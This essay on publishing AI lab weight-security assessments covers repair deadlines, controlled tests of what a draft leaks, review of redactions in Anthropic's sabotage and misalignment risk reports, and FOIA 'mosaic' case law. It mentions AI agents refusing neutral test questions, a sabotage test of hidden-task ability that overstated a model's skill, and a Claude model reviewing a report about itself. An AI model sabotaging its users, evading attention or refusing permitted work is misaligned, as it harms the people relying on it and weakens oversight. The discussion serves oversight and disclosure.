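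The office should avoid publishing results under both standards for the same quarter. If the new standard adds a single requirement, readers can infer that a lab meeting only the old standard has failed that requirement. They can make nearly the same inference when the standard changes between consecutive quarters, so the office should wait longer before publishing the first results under a new standard.

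### A deadline for faults that nobody repairs

All these rules also benefit a lab that never fixes anything. If the office publishes only notices, D could stay below SL3 for three years, and the public would see only the same sentence repeated in twelve notices.

US power grid regulators have gone further than uniform wording. In August 2019, staff at the energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC proposed publishing the names of companies that broke the grid's cybersecurity rules. They dropped the proposal in 2020 because of the security risks, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020). NERC also stopped posting the filings, even in redacted form. Attackers now have no new filings to compare, but the public can't see whether the same company breaks the rules every year.

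Project Zero's experience supports a firm deadline. For over a decade, its researchers had let software makers choose when to disclose a flaw. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, under the deadline policy, companies had repaired 95.5% of the flaws in time. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since February 2015, they repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The number of repairs made during the grace period suggests that the deadline put pressure on the companies, though the team has no comparison group to prove it.

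A lab needs more time than that, because some protections take years to build. It also needs more discretion. Project Zero argues that publishing an unrepaired flaw barely helps attackers, who typically need several other flaws to complete an attack, but a gap at one of the few labs with a leading model may be much more valuable to them.

The team's newer practice is a better guide to the level of detail. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it has announced the report, naming the company, the product, the date and the deadline. It withholds technical details until the deadline, and Willis (2025) calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On November 3, 2026, the public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, included flaws reported to Apple four days earlier. The early notice is meant for other companies that must pass a repair on to their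 own customers. Willis concedes that if a company can fix the problem alone, the notice may only bring it unwelcome attention. Most AI labs are in that position with their weights, so a similar notice makes more sense at the end of the repair period than at the start.

If the office publishes named results after four quarters, it already has a deadline, since D's failure comes out at the end of quarter 9 whether or not D has repaired it. A series of notices, counts or bands needs a separate one. Four quarters would be reasonable there too, with at most one more if D can show that the repair is nearly finished. After that, the office would publish a general statement:

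> Lab D has not met SL3 for more than a year. The office has told the lab what it needs to correct.

The statement omits the cause, the site and the expected repair date, but it still makes D a target, so D should have temporary protections in place before the statement is published. Discussing a failure in general terms need not be disastrous. POGO recalled in its *Public Comment* (2008) that people had not considered the debate about the failed guard test at Livermore a roadmap for terrorists, although POGO was arguing for more openness at the time.

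The office should announce the deadline when the series begins, before it knows which lab will miss it. As long as no such statement appears, the public can then infer even from the identical notices that, as far as the office knows, no lab has been below SL3 for longer than the deadline allows.

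## Testing a draft and checking its redactions

Just before release, an assessor can still catch a draft that might help a thief infer something the lab keeps secret, or one that leaves out so much that it misleads the public. The writer will struggle to notice either problem, because people who know the full story tend to read it into the text.

### A controlled test

Suppose the government office has drafted its September report on Larkfield and wants to know how much a stranger could work out from it. It can run an experiment with two groups of readers, who may be people, AI agents or both.

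1. Someone who knows Larkfield's defences but hasn't seen the draft writes questions with definite answers, such as "Does the second site meet the standard?" A colleague who has seen the draft adds questions about any inference the office already suspects.
2. The office assigns readers to the groups at random. One group gets the inventory of public statements and the draft. The control group gets only the inventory.
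3. Both groups answer the same questions, with the same time and tools, and give a probability for each answer.
4. Someone who doesn't know which group an answer came from marks them all.
5. The office compares the groups' accuracy.

Without a control group, the office would blame the draft for inferences that clever readers can already make from old documents. The office also needs the probabilities because a draft can help a thief without changing the answer. A reader who goes from 60% to 95% sure that the second site is weaker gives the same answer, but is much more likely to act on it.

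Some questions should cover things the public ought to learn, such as whether anyone independent has inspected the lab. The office marks these separately because a good draft improves the answers to them and barely changes the answers to the rest.

AI agents make the test cheap, but they may refuse questions that sound like preparation for a theft. Refusals can hide a leak, so the office should word its questions neutrally and count how many questions each group refuses.

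### How many questions it takes

Suppose the test has 40 questions about Larkfield's defences, and the office takes the most common answer in each group.

| | Draft group right | Draft group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Control group right** | 14 | 2 |
| **Control group wrong** | 8 | 16 |

The control group got 16 questions right (40%) and the draft group 22 (55%). This is weak evidence that the draft helped, even though a rise of 15 percentage points looks serious. The groups did equally well on 30 questions. On the other ten, the draft group did better eight times and the control group twice. If the draft made no difference, each of those ten results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. With 60 questions and the same proportions, the split would be twelve to three, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only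 about 3.5% of the time.

The office should choose the number of questions beforehand. Let a be the share of questions that only the draft group is likely to get right, and b the share that only the control group is likely to get right. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number needed is roughly

n = [1.96 √(a + b) + 0.84 √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

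With a = 20% and b = 5%, as in the example, the office needs about 85 questions. To detect a rise of five points, with a = 10% and b = 5%, it needs about 470. Nobody could write 470 separate questions about one lab's defences, so the test can find a large leak but can't rule out a small one. Running the same AI agent a thousand times doesn't help, because the test still has only 40 questions. Several questions about the same fact also add less information than questions about different facts, since readers tend to get them all right or all wrong.

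Average accuracy can also understate the risk from one critical answer. If the draft helps readers with only one question out of 40, the average rises by just 2.5 percentage points, even if that question is which site to attack. The office should therefore mark a few questions as critical in advance and check the results for each one separately.

Extra readers help when testing a single question. Suppose 4 of 20 readers in the control group pick the weaker site, and 14 of 20 in the draft group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a thousand. If there are five critical questions, the office should set the significance threshold for each at 1% instead of 5%, because each added question makes a fluke more likely.

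This result can replace a guess in the estimate of marginal uplift. With the draft, the share of readers who knew which site was weaker rose by 50 percentage points. If half of attackers would have found the weaker site without the draft, and those who know it succeed 20% of the time, the draft adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or five percentage points, to the chance of a successful theft.

If a draft fails, the office should test the revised version on new readers and include some questions it has held back. Otherwise the writer may revise the draft only enough to pass the old questions. The office should also repeat the test with likely future statements added to both groups' files, because a total for five labs may pass today but fail badly once three of them have announced their results.

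### The motivated intruder

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a related check for organisations that want to publish data about people without identifying them. The organisation imagines a "motivated intruder" who starts without special knowledge and wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The regulator doesn't assume the intruder can hack computers or will commit a crime.

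A weight thief is willing to commit a crime, so an assessor has to imagine a stronger intruder than one who obeys the law. RAND's security levels describe several, and for a lab that aims at SL3, the right one to imagine is a criminal syndicate or an employee with sensitive access. The office can't hand its testers stolen documents, but it can give them two or three facts that a former employee would probably remember and see how much further they get.

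The intruder should first search freely, without the draft, for documents that the inventory missed. An AI agent that searched the web with access to the draft could leak its contents through its search terms, as the assistants in the MosaicLeaks experiment leaked company facts. After the search, the office can add the new documents to the inventory, save copies, and run the controlled test offline.

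Officials who answer FOIA requests have the same problem with far more documents. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues that Congress designed FOIA for paper, while agencies now release data in bulk and AI can combine it. Under what she calls the "blind requester" principle, people don't have to explain why they want a record, and she describes sophisticated requesters who use large requests and lawsuits to reconstruct sensitive law enforcement databases. In her graduate thesis, *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, she proposes that agencies use AI to assess the risk of a release beforehand. Seldon reports in *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* that Simmons also wants agencies to apply existing federal data protection practices to FOIA.

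The proposal makes sense, because no official can remember every earlier release. But an AI model asked whether a record could reveal something in combination with others will nearly always answer yes. An agency that prefers secrecy could then use those answers to justify withholding almost any record, and Simmons's own employer has fought such requests in court. The screening also needs a control, a second run without the new record. The agency should worry only about what the model can infer in the first run but not in the second.

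### Protecting the test

The test records would be more useful to a thief than the draft, because the answers to the test questions amount to a list of the lab's defences and the readers' notes show which inferences work.

Attackers also target assessors. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others systematically probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

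METR's rules for confidential information are a reasonable guide to storing a test. In February, METR (2026) described sorting information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The office could likewise use a codename for Larkfield, store the answers apart from the questions, and give most staff only the final scores. If the office uses an AI model on another company's servers, that company may receive the whole file, so a model that runs on the office's own computers is safer. A private auditor can destroy the readers' notes once the draft is released, but a government office has to follow the rules on federal records, so it should decide how to mark and protect the papers before it creates them.

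### Checking what the draft leaves out

A blank page would pass every test described so far, because none of them checks whether the assessor has cut too much. An assessor can adapt the same experiment to check this. One group reads the full findings, another reads the redacted version, and both say whether the lab meets the standard. If 5 of 20 readers of the full version think Larkfield meets SL3, but 16 of 20 readers of the redacted version do, the cuts have changed the conclusion. Readers of the full version need permission to see it, which is another reason to use AI agents.

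Labs don't publish tests of this kind, but Anthropic has let outsiders check its redactions. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic aims to redact as little as possible. Its reasons for redacting include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, much as SB 53 requires, though it warns that many of the reasons will be very general. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading redaction.

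Outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so significant that someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The company's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, decide whether the redactions go that far. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but had not done so for the August report when The Next Web wrote about it.

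These rules suit weight security less well than other subjects. If none of its models had crossed the research threshold, a lab could redact its whole chapter on protecting the weights without triggering a compulsory review. The policy also calls for reviewers who are expert in testing dangerous AI capabilities, who may know little about break-ins. But it lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers, so the company could give the security chapter to a security specialist.

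### What METR found

The first trial of this kind of review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Anthropic (2025) redacted some text because it could help people misuse models or was commercially sensitive, and asked METR to comment on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes them as relatively small and justified on balance. It also confirms that Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, which assured readers that nothing was missing elsewhere.

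METR objected to one gap left by the redactions because its view of the models depended partly on the missing evidence, which concerned how much the models differed from earlier ones. It asked Anthropic to summarise that evidence, and the final version described the kind of evidence METR had seen but still withheld the figures. A security assessor could do the same, for example by stating that the conclusion rests on the lab's access records without describing them.

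Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had five redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR also checked the label giving the reason for each redaction, which is all that readers who can't see the passage have to judge it by. Anthropic had cited intellectual property for four passages, though one of them contained only commercially sensitive information. METR wanted the fifth label, "public safety", to mention operational security as well.

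Information that never entered the report is harder to check. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published those answers. In one of them, Anthropic admitted that a test of the model's ability to complete a hidden task without attracting attention used a flawed method, and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught. The public version had no redaction to show that this fact was missing. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report's chapter on automated research, it had no specific redactions to judge, but it again considered nonpublic evidence and tried to indicate where that evidence informed its conclusions.

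Zvi Mowshowitz read the August Risk Report as moderately good news, assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer of redactions should therefore ask for the evidence behind each conclusion as well as the blacked-out passages.

### When the lab can edit the reviewer

How much readers can infer from what a review leaves out depends on the review's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their work. Anthropic did neither, and they kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but under such terms the public may never learn of a review that a lab vetoed.

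By November the terms were better. Anthropic could still redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason was commercial and may be a good one, but it is unrelated to the mosaic effect.

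In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that section. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

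The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out the doubt, which matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of the threshold that can make an outside review compulsory. An edit could similarly change "Larkfield probably meets SL3, by a narrow margin" to "Larkfield meets SL3", which is a different finding, and a reviewer who looks only for black bars would miss the change.

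People disagree about how far the public should have to trust reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants readers to see enough evidence to form their own view, partly because they could then tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts that redactions will limit this. She is writing about loss of control over AI systems, where outside scientists can contribute a great deal. In weight security, the best evidence is often a description of the defences, so the public has to trust reviewers more. Reviewers can still publish their method, the access they had, and whether their conclusion depends on anything they had to leave out.

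METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes that last statement in a single sentence. It states that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything else important to the conclusions. An office that assesses five labs could use one such sentence for all of them, but it should be careful with the exceptions, because a note against one lab's name would draw attention to that lab.

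### Claude's review

Anthropic also asked its own model to check the misalignment chapter of the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. The review took 24 minutes.

Claude called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have described the incident more abstractly. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first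 two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

Claude declared its conflict of interest at the start. Anthropic trained Claude, chose the question, controlled the access and decided what to publish, and the chapter was about Claude models. Claude's praise is therefore weak evidence. Its criticisms deserve more weight because they went against both its own interests and Anthropic's, and because a person would need weeks to search that many internal records.

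A lab could reduce the conflict by running another developer's downloadable model on its own computers, which would keep the documents inside the lab. It could also test the reviewer by adding unjustified redactions to a draft and counting how many it finds. If the reviewer finds only four out of ten, its approval of the other redactions is weak evidence that they are justified.

The review also shows that checking redactions can add to a mosaic. Readers learned from it that a hidden incident existed and that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. This probably did no harm in a chapter on misalignment, but in a chapter on weight security, knowing that a hidden incident exists might give a thief a reason to look for it. The assessor should therefore also check the reviewer's comments against the release log.

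### Signs that a mosaic argument is hiding bad news

Hiding an unfixed weakness usually protects a lab from both theft and embarrassment, so a single redaction seldom proves why the lab made it. The pattern of redactions across a whole report is more revealing. Suppose two people rate every passage for how much it would help an attacker and how embarrassing it is, without knowing which passages the lab wants to cut. They find 20 passages that would hardly help an attacker, ten of them embarrassing and ten neutral. If the lab has cut eight of the embarrassing passages but only one of the neutral ones, it needs to give a reason other than security for the difference.

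A change in what a company treats as sensitive can be just as telling. If Larkfield boasted last year that it employed 40 security engineers, and now calls the number sensitive after dismissing half of them, the number hasn't become that much more useful to thieves. Larkfield might reply, perhaps correctly, that it should never have published the figure, but this would be more convincing if it had stopped publishing such figures before the dismissals.

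For each redaction justified by a mosaic argument, the lab or office should keep a private note of the passage, the public documents a thief would combine it with, and the fact the thief would learn. A general claim that "an adversary could combine this with other information" is too vague to check. An outside reviewer can check a specific note in minutes, or give it to the two groups of readers and see whether the inference works.

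The note also needs an end date. If Larkfield withholds the cause of a fault because the fault is still open, that reason no longer applies once the repair has passed a retest and any other affected lab has fixed the same fault. Some facts, such as the layout of a site, may stay useful to a thief for years, but even these need a review date. If a lab can't name any event or date after which it would publish, it is probably protecting something other than its weights.

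## Defending or contesting a refusal in court

If a government office refuses a FOIA request for a security assessment, the requester can sue, and a federal judge decides whether one of the Act's exemptions covers what the office withheld. Suppose a newspaper asks the office for its full report on lab D, which will stay below SL3 until March because of weak checks on suppliers. The office releases a few pages and withholds the rest, arguing that a thief could combine the withheld pages with what is already public.

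US courts have accepted mosaic arguments in FOIA cases since 1980, mostly from intelligence agencies. They have also set limits, some of which affect the formats the office might want to use.

### What the agency has to prove

FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency. The judge reviews the refusal afresh and may read the withheld pages in private (in camera review). Most cases end without a trial because the judge can decide from declarations, which are sworn written statements by officials. According to Tamm (1985), in *Abbotts v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the agency wins without a trial if its declarations describe the information and the reasons for withholding it with reasonable specificity, connect them logically to an exemption, and are not undermined by contrary evidence or signs of bad faith.

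When an agency relies on classification, judges also give its declarations "substantial weight". The Department of Justice explains in its guide to Exemption 1 that any prediction of harm is speculative to some extent, and that courts don't demand proof of actual harm. But the exemption covers only information that an official has actually classified.

The guide describes one mosaic claim that succeeded even though all the material was public. In 2017, a judge let the department withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database whose pages any subscriber can look up. The judge accepted that the printouts could reveal national security information that nobody would notice by reading them in isolation, presumably because the selection showed what government lawyers had been researching.

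Since 2016, the Act has also allowed an agency to withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The best-known mosaic rulings predate this rule, so a requester can argue that the rulings' deferential language toward agencies no longer decides the case. However, an agency that relies on classification has always had to be able to describe the damage disclosure could cause.

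### How the argument entered FOIA law

The passage that agencies like to quote, about fitting innocuous pieces into a mosaic, comes from *Halkin v. Helms*, a surveillance suit rather than a FOIA case. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit altogether. The trial judge had ordered officials to admit or deny that they had collected some of the plaintiffs' telegrams, because congressional investigators had already described that program at length. The D.C. Circuit applied the "utmost deference" and reversed the order, despite the government's admission in another case that it had acquired six messages of a single plaintiff.

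Three of the court's judges wanted to rehear *Halkin*. Judge Bazelon, joined by Chief Judge Wright, objected that the panel had accepted the government's secret declarations at face value. He also found it odd that a FOIA requester with no special need for a document would get a more searching review than somebody who needed the same information to defend a constitutional right. Bazelon lost, but his comparison still helps FOIA requesters because it confirms that *Halkin* applied a more deferential standard than FOIA does.

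The D.C. Circuit applied the idea to FOIA two years later in *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980). Morton Halperin had asked for the bills and fee agreements of private lawyers who worked for the CIA. The agency argued that an analyst could infer a large covert operation from a large bill, and the court compared such details to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. The court allowed the CIA to withhold the details under Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. It also held that if an agency's statements about national security are reasonably specific, judges should not conduct a detailed inquiry into whether they agree.

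Agencies soon tried the argument outside national security. In 1982, a trial judge relied on *Halperin* to protect the medical privacy of members of Congress, as the Department of Justice reported at the time. The judge reasoned that the name of a drug supplied to Congress's physician could be the missing piece of information for someone who already knew a little about a member's health. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in 1983 because there was only a possibility that anyone could connect a drug with a particular patient. An office that wants to rely on *Halperin* therefore needs a real connection to national security.

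In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court approved the mosaic argument for intelligence sources. The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA program of research into brainwashing and interrogation at 80 institutions. The CIA had named the institutions that did not object, but refused to name the others or the individual researchers. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources and that a knowledgeable observer who learned where the work took place could often deduce who had done it. The CIA director could therefore withhold such "superficially innocuous information." The Court also gave the example of a subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anybody could buy the journal, but a foreign government that learned the CIA read it might make it less useful.

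Justices Marshall and Brennan agreed with the result but not with the reasoning. The CIA had once classified the list of researchers, then declassified it, and refused to classify it again despite the trial judge's repeated suggestions. The justices objected that the agency, by relying on Exemption 3 and the law on intelligence sources, avoided having to show that disclosure would damage national security. This limits how much an office that assesses AI labs can take from the case, because Congress had given the CIA's director a duty to protect intelligence sources, and no comparable law covers assessments of how companies guard model weights.

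### The official number

*Abbotts* is closer to weight security than the spy cases are. In 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study of the risks of recycling plutonium, but blacked out a page that gave the number of attackers a nuclear facility should be able to repel. Public interest groups asked for the page. They could point to a 1974 study that mentioned fifteen highly trained men, a 1975 study that estimated six to eight attackers and probably no more than twelve, and a military intelligence memo that recommended preparing for about twelve.

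The trial judge ordered the NRC to release the page because similar figures were already public. Tamm, writing for a unanimous panel, reversed the order because none of the public figures was official. The secret number might well match one of them, but an attacker could only guess which. An NRC official had explained that anyone who knew the number could calculate how large an assault force to bring.

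The trial judge also pointed out that the page gave ranges rather than exact numbers, and that existing facilities were built to repel larger groups than the policy required, so a terrorist would still have had to guess at the real defences. Tamm agreed with both points but found them irrelevant, because Exemption 1 protects even a small piece of properly classified information, and this piece would have reduced an attacker's uncertainty.

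RAND's security levels fit this case closely, because anyone can look up what SL3 means and bloggers already guess which labs have reached it. If the office properly classified its finding that D is below SL3, *Abbotts* suggests that it could withhold the finding even from people who strongly suspect it, because the office's confirmation would end the guessing. The case also shows that a court may require little uplift. Tamm asked only whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to do damage, not how much the number would raise the chance of a successful attack.

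### A complete list

*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) strengthened mosaic claims more than any other ruling after September 11, 2001. The government had detained more than a thousand people in its investigation of the attacks, and civil liberties groups asked for their names and other details. A trial judge ordered the government to release most of the names. The D.C. Circuit reversed, 2–1, under Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings. The majority accepted that a full list could show terrorist groups where the investigation was focused and which of their members it had missed.

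Judge Tatel dissented. He accepted that some of the information might be too dangerous to release, but thought the majority had deferred to vague and poorly explained reasons for withholding all of it.

The trial judge had wanted each disclosure assessed individually, but the majority held that the exemption did not require this. An agency can therefore defend a collection such as the office's sixty results as a group if the danger comes from what the results reveal together. This does not mean an agency can withhold anything stored near a secret, a question that came up thirteen years later.

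### The haystack

In *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), journalists and nonprofit groups had asked the FBI for the records it creates when it answers FOIA requests. These include "search slips", which list the files an employee checked. The FBI refused to release any slip from the previous 25 years that concerned investigative files.

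The FBI's reason had some merit. In rare cases, such as a secret criminal investigation whose target doesn't know about it, the law lets the FBI tell a requester that no records exist. But the search slip for that request would list the file. If somebody asked for 50 slips and the FBI released 49, the missing one would reveal that records existed. A redacted slip would also show that the FBI had something to hide.

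Judge Randolph Moss called this a serious problem but ruled against the FBI. In the latest year for which he had figures, the Justice Department had used these special powers in 145 of more than 60,000 requests, or about one in 430. The FBI admitted that the great majority of slips contained nothing the law protected. Moss explained that in a mosaic claim, an agency argues that a harmless-looking record is itself exempt because of what it would reveal alongside others. The FBI was instead collecting unprotected records into "a haystack in which to hide" the protected ones.

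In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release data about how it stored explosives and what an explosion might do. The Supreme Court recognised the strength of the Navy's safety concerns but held that the exemption the Navy had cited covered only personnel matters. The Court added that if the other exemptions left a gap, the government could ask Congress to fill it. After *Milner*, an agency that shows a record would help an attacker must still find an exemption that covers the record.

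The FBI had more success after it narrowed its claim. In March 2017, Moss allowed it to withhold FOIA processing records case by case when a savvy requester could combine them to reveal protected information, as Linhorst (2017) reported in *FBI Can Withhold Sensitive FOIA Processing Records, DC District Court Rules*. Ryan Shapiro had filed 58 requests for FBI files on animal-rights activists and received 42 "no records" replies, so he had many to compare.

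### What the haystack means for the five labs

The 2016 ruling makes it harder for the office to give the same answer about every lab, which is one of the safest ways to speak about several of them. The office may send every reporter the same "no comment" because it has no duty to answer them, but FOIA requires it to release anything that isn't covered by an exemption.

Suppose the newspaper asks for this quarter's results for all five labs, and A, B and C have met SL3 while D and E have not. If the office releases the results for A, B and C and refuses the other two, it reveals that D and E have not met SL3. If it refuses all five only to avoid this, it is doing what the FBI did.

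The office has a better argument if it has already announced that three of the five met SL3. Each pass it releases then raises the probability that D fell short. This is a mosaic claim because the office can explain what each record would add. Without the published total, readers could infer nothing about D from A's pass, and the office would have to release that record unless it had a separate reason to withhold it. This gives the office a strange incentive to publish a total first, because doing so would strengthen its case for withholding everything else.

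The separate reason might be that disclosing a pass is harmful in itself, as a "no" would have been in *Halkin*. A thief who knows that A is strong can rule it out as a target. But an official would have to describe how revealing that A is well protected would damage national security, and this seems hard to do convincingly. An office that expects FOIA requests should therefore decide before the first assessment whether it will classify passes and failures alike, and on what grounds. A judge will find a uniform policy more believable if the office adopted it before it had any embarrassing results to withhold.

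### When hackers are the adversary

The longest test of a security argument began when Susan Long and David Burnham asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the documentation of two databases that it uses to track people through the immigration system. They wanted the names of the tables and fields, the meanings of the codes, the software version, and the schemas (diagrams of how the tables connect), but not anyone's records. ICE replied that hackers could use almost all of this.

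In 2015, the judge agreed that the risk of a cyberattack could justify withholding under Exemption 7(E), but he was not convinced that releasing these documents would increase that risk. In 2017, he still had real doubts after ICE submitted more evidence, so he held a hearing where witnesses testified about how an attacker might use the material. In 2020, he let ICE withhold the schemas, calling this sort of information a "thieves' map" that would help a hacker carry out a more targeted attack with less chance of detection. He thought much of the rest was probably harmless and ordered ICE to separate it.

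ICE then reviewed the material line by line and still withheld a good deal of it. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court judge for the District of Columbia in *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* went through what remained.

Much of the argument was about linking fields. For example, one table might list lawyers with their identification numbers, and another might list cases with the number of the lawyer in each. Someone who knows that the two numbers match knows how the tables fit together. Both sides agreed that ICE could hide the names of such fields, but they disagreed about almost everything else related to them.

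| What ICE withheld | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and data types of linking fields | May withhold | ICE explained how they would reveal which tables connect |
| Plain-English translations of those fields' names | Must release | ICE gave only a general assertion, and its own witness had described such translations as a way to reduce the risk |
| Fields whose codes a separate table explains | Must release | ICE had hidden the same codes in one place but not in another, and its witness had testified that some were not linking fields |
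| Links to other active law enforcement databases | May withhold | The public knows that many of these databases exist, but not how ICE connects them |
| References to databases no longer in use | Must release | ICE did not show that they would reveal anything about an active system |

An agency that relies on Exemption 7(E) has to show logically how a release might create a risk that somebody will get around the law, which other judges have called a "relatively low bar". ICE failed to meet it for several categories of redactions because it repeated conclusions, left contradictions unexplained, or said that it could neither confirm nor deny what it had redacted. The judge pointed out that ICE could have shown him anything too sensitive for a public filing, but had chosen not to.

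The requesters won much of this by building a small mosaic of their own, comparing the redacted pages with earlier releases to work out many of the hidden words. A spreadsheet that ICE had released in 2023 in answer to another request seemed to contain the translations it was now withholding. But the method also hurt them once, when they worked out that a hidden word in one column was probably the name of a part of the database. The judge agreed with ICE that this word revealed a link.

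For an AI lab, the equivalent of a schema is a description of how its protections depend on each other. Under this reasoning, the office would have a good chance of withholding that description, if Exemption 7(E) applied at all. It would have a much weaker case for withholding the name of a standard, the title of a control that every lab has, or a plain description of equipment that D has since removed.

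The suit began in 2014, more than eleven years before this ruling. D expects to finish its repair in March, so a newspaper that sues now will probably still be in court long after the main reason for secrecy has gone. It may get the information sooner by waiting for the retest and then sending a new request.

### How much judges should defer

The best argument for deference is that judges see only a small part of the relevant facts. In *Sims*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the director of an intelligence agency must be familiar with "the whole picture" and that even explaining a refusal could give a foreign intelligence service valuable information. A judge can also correct a mistake in favour of secrecy later, but cannot undo a release.

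David Pozen accepted most of this in his 2005 article but still wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely. He argued that agencies had begun to use the theory more aggressively after September 11, in ways that were open to abuse and hard to reconcile with FOIA's text and purpose. He also complained that some uses are unfalsifiable. If nothing bad follows a release, the agency can say the adversary is still collecting pieces, and if the agency can't name the other pieces, it can say only the adversary knows what they are. Jameel Jaffer's point that nobody disputes the theory as a description of the world supports a similar conclusion, because a declaration that only explains how mosaics work proves nothing about the pages in dispute.

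In 1973, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review an official's decision to classify a document. Congress overturned that ruling the next year, over President Ford's veto, and told judges to decide for themselves whether an agency had classified a document properly. Both Bazelon in *Halkin* and Marshall in *Sims* complained that their colleagues were giving up this power.

The cases suggest that expertise settles less than agencies claim. In *Halkin*, the trial judge heard the National Security Agency's secret testimony and was not persuaded that an answer about the telegrams would do harm. Bazelon read the secret declarations and wasn't persuaded either, but the three judges on the panel were. In *Long*, an ICE official's testimony at the hearing undermined parts of his own written declarations, a problem that would have gone unnoticed if the judge had simply accepted them.

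It seems reasonable for judges to defer to an agency about what an adversary could do with a fact. Deference seems much less reasonable on whether the fact is already public, whether a sentence can be released without the one next to it, or whether today's declaration agrees with last year's testimony, because judges are good at answering those questions. An office that assesses AI labs also has a weaker claim to deference than the CIA, because it is new and nobody has much experience of how weight thieves combine information. It can partly make up for this with evidence. If it has tested its draft on two groups of readers, one with the disputed page and one without, it can show a judge how many more readers found the weaker site when they had the page. Such a test makes it possible to falsify the office's claim that the page would help thieves.

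Some judges will not ask for such evidence. In the Twitter case, the Ninth Circuit found classified declarations sufficient, even though it applied a tougher standard than FOIA's.

### Which exemptions fit a report on an AI lab

Four exemptions are the most likely candidates for the report on D.

| Exemption | What it could cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | The link between D's name, its unmet level and its repair date | An official must have classified it properly, and not to save anyone embarrassment |
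| 3: information another statute protects | Material that D submitted under a law that guarantees secrecy | No general statute protects findings about weight security |
| 4: trade secrets and confidential business information | D's own diagrams, records and supplier contracts | It covers what the office obtained from D, not the office's own opinion of it |
| 7(E): law enforcement techniques and guidelines | Methods for investigating thefts of weights | The office must have compiled the record for law enforcement purposes |

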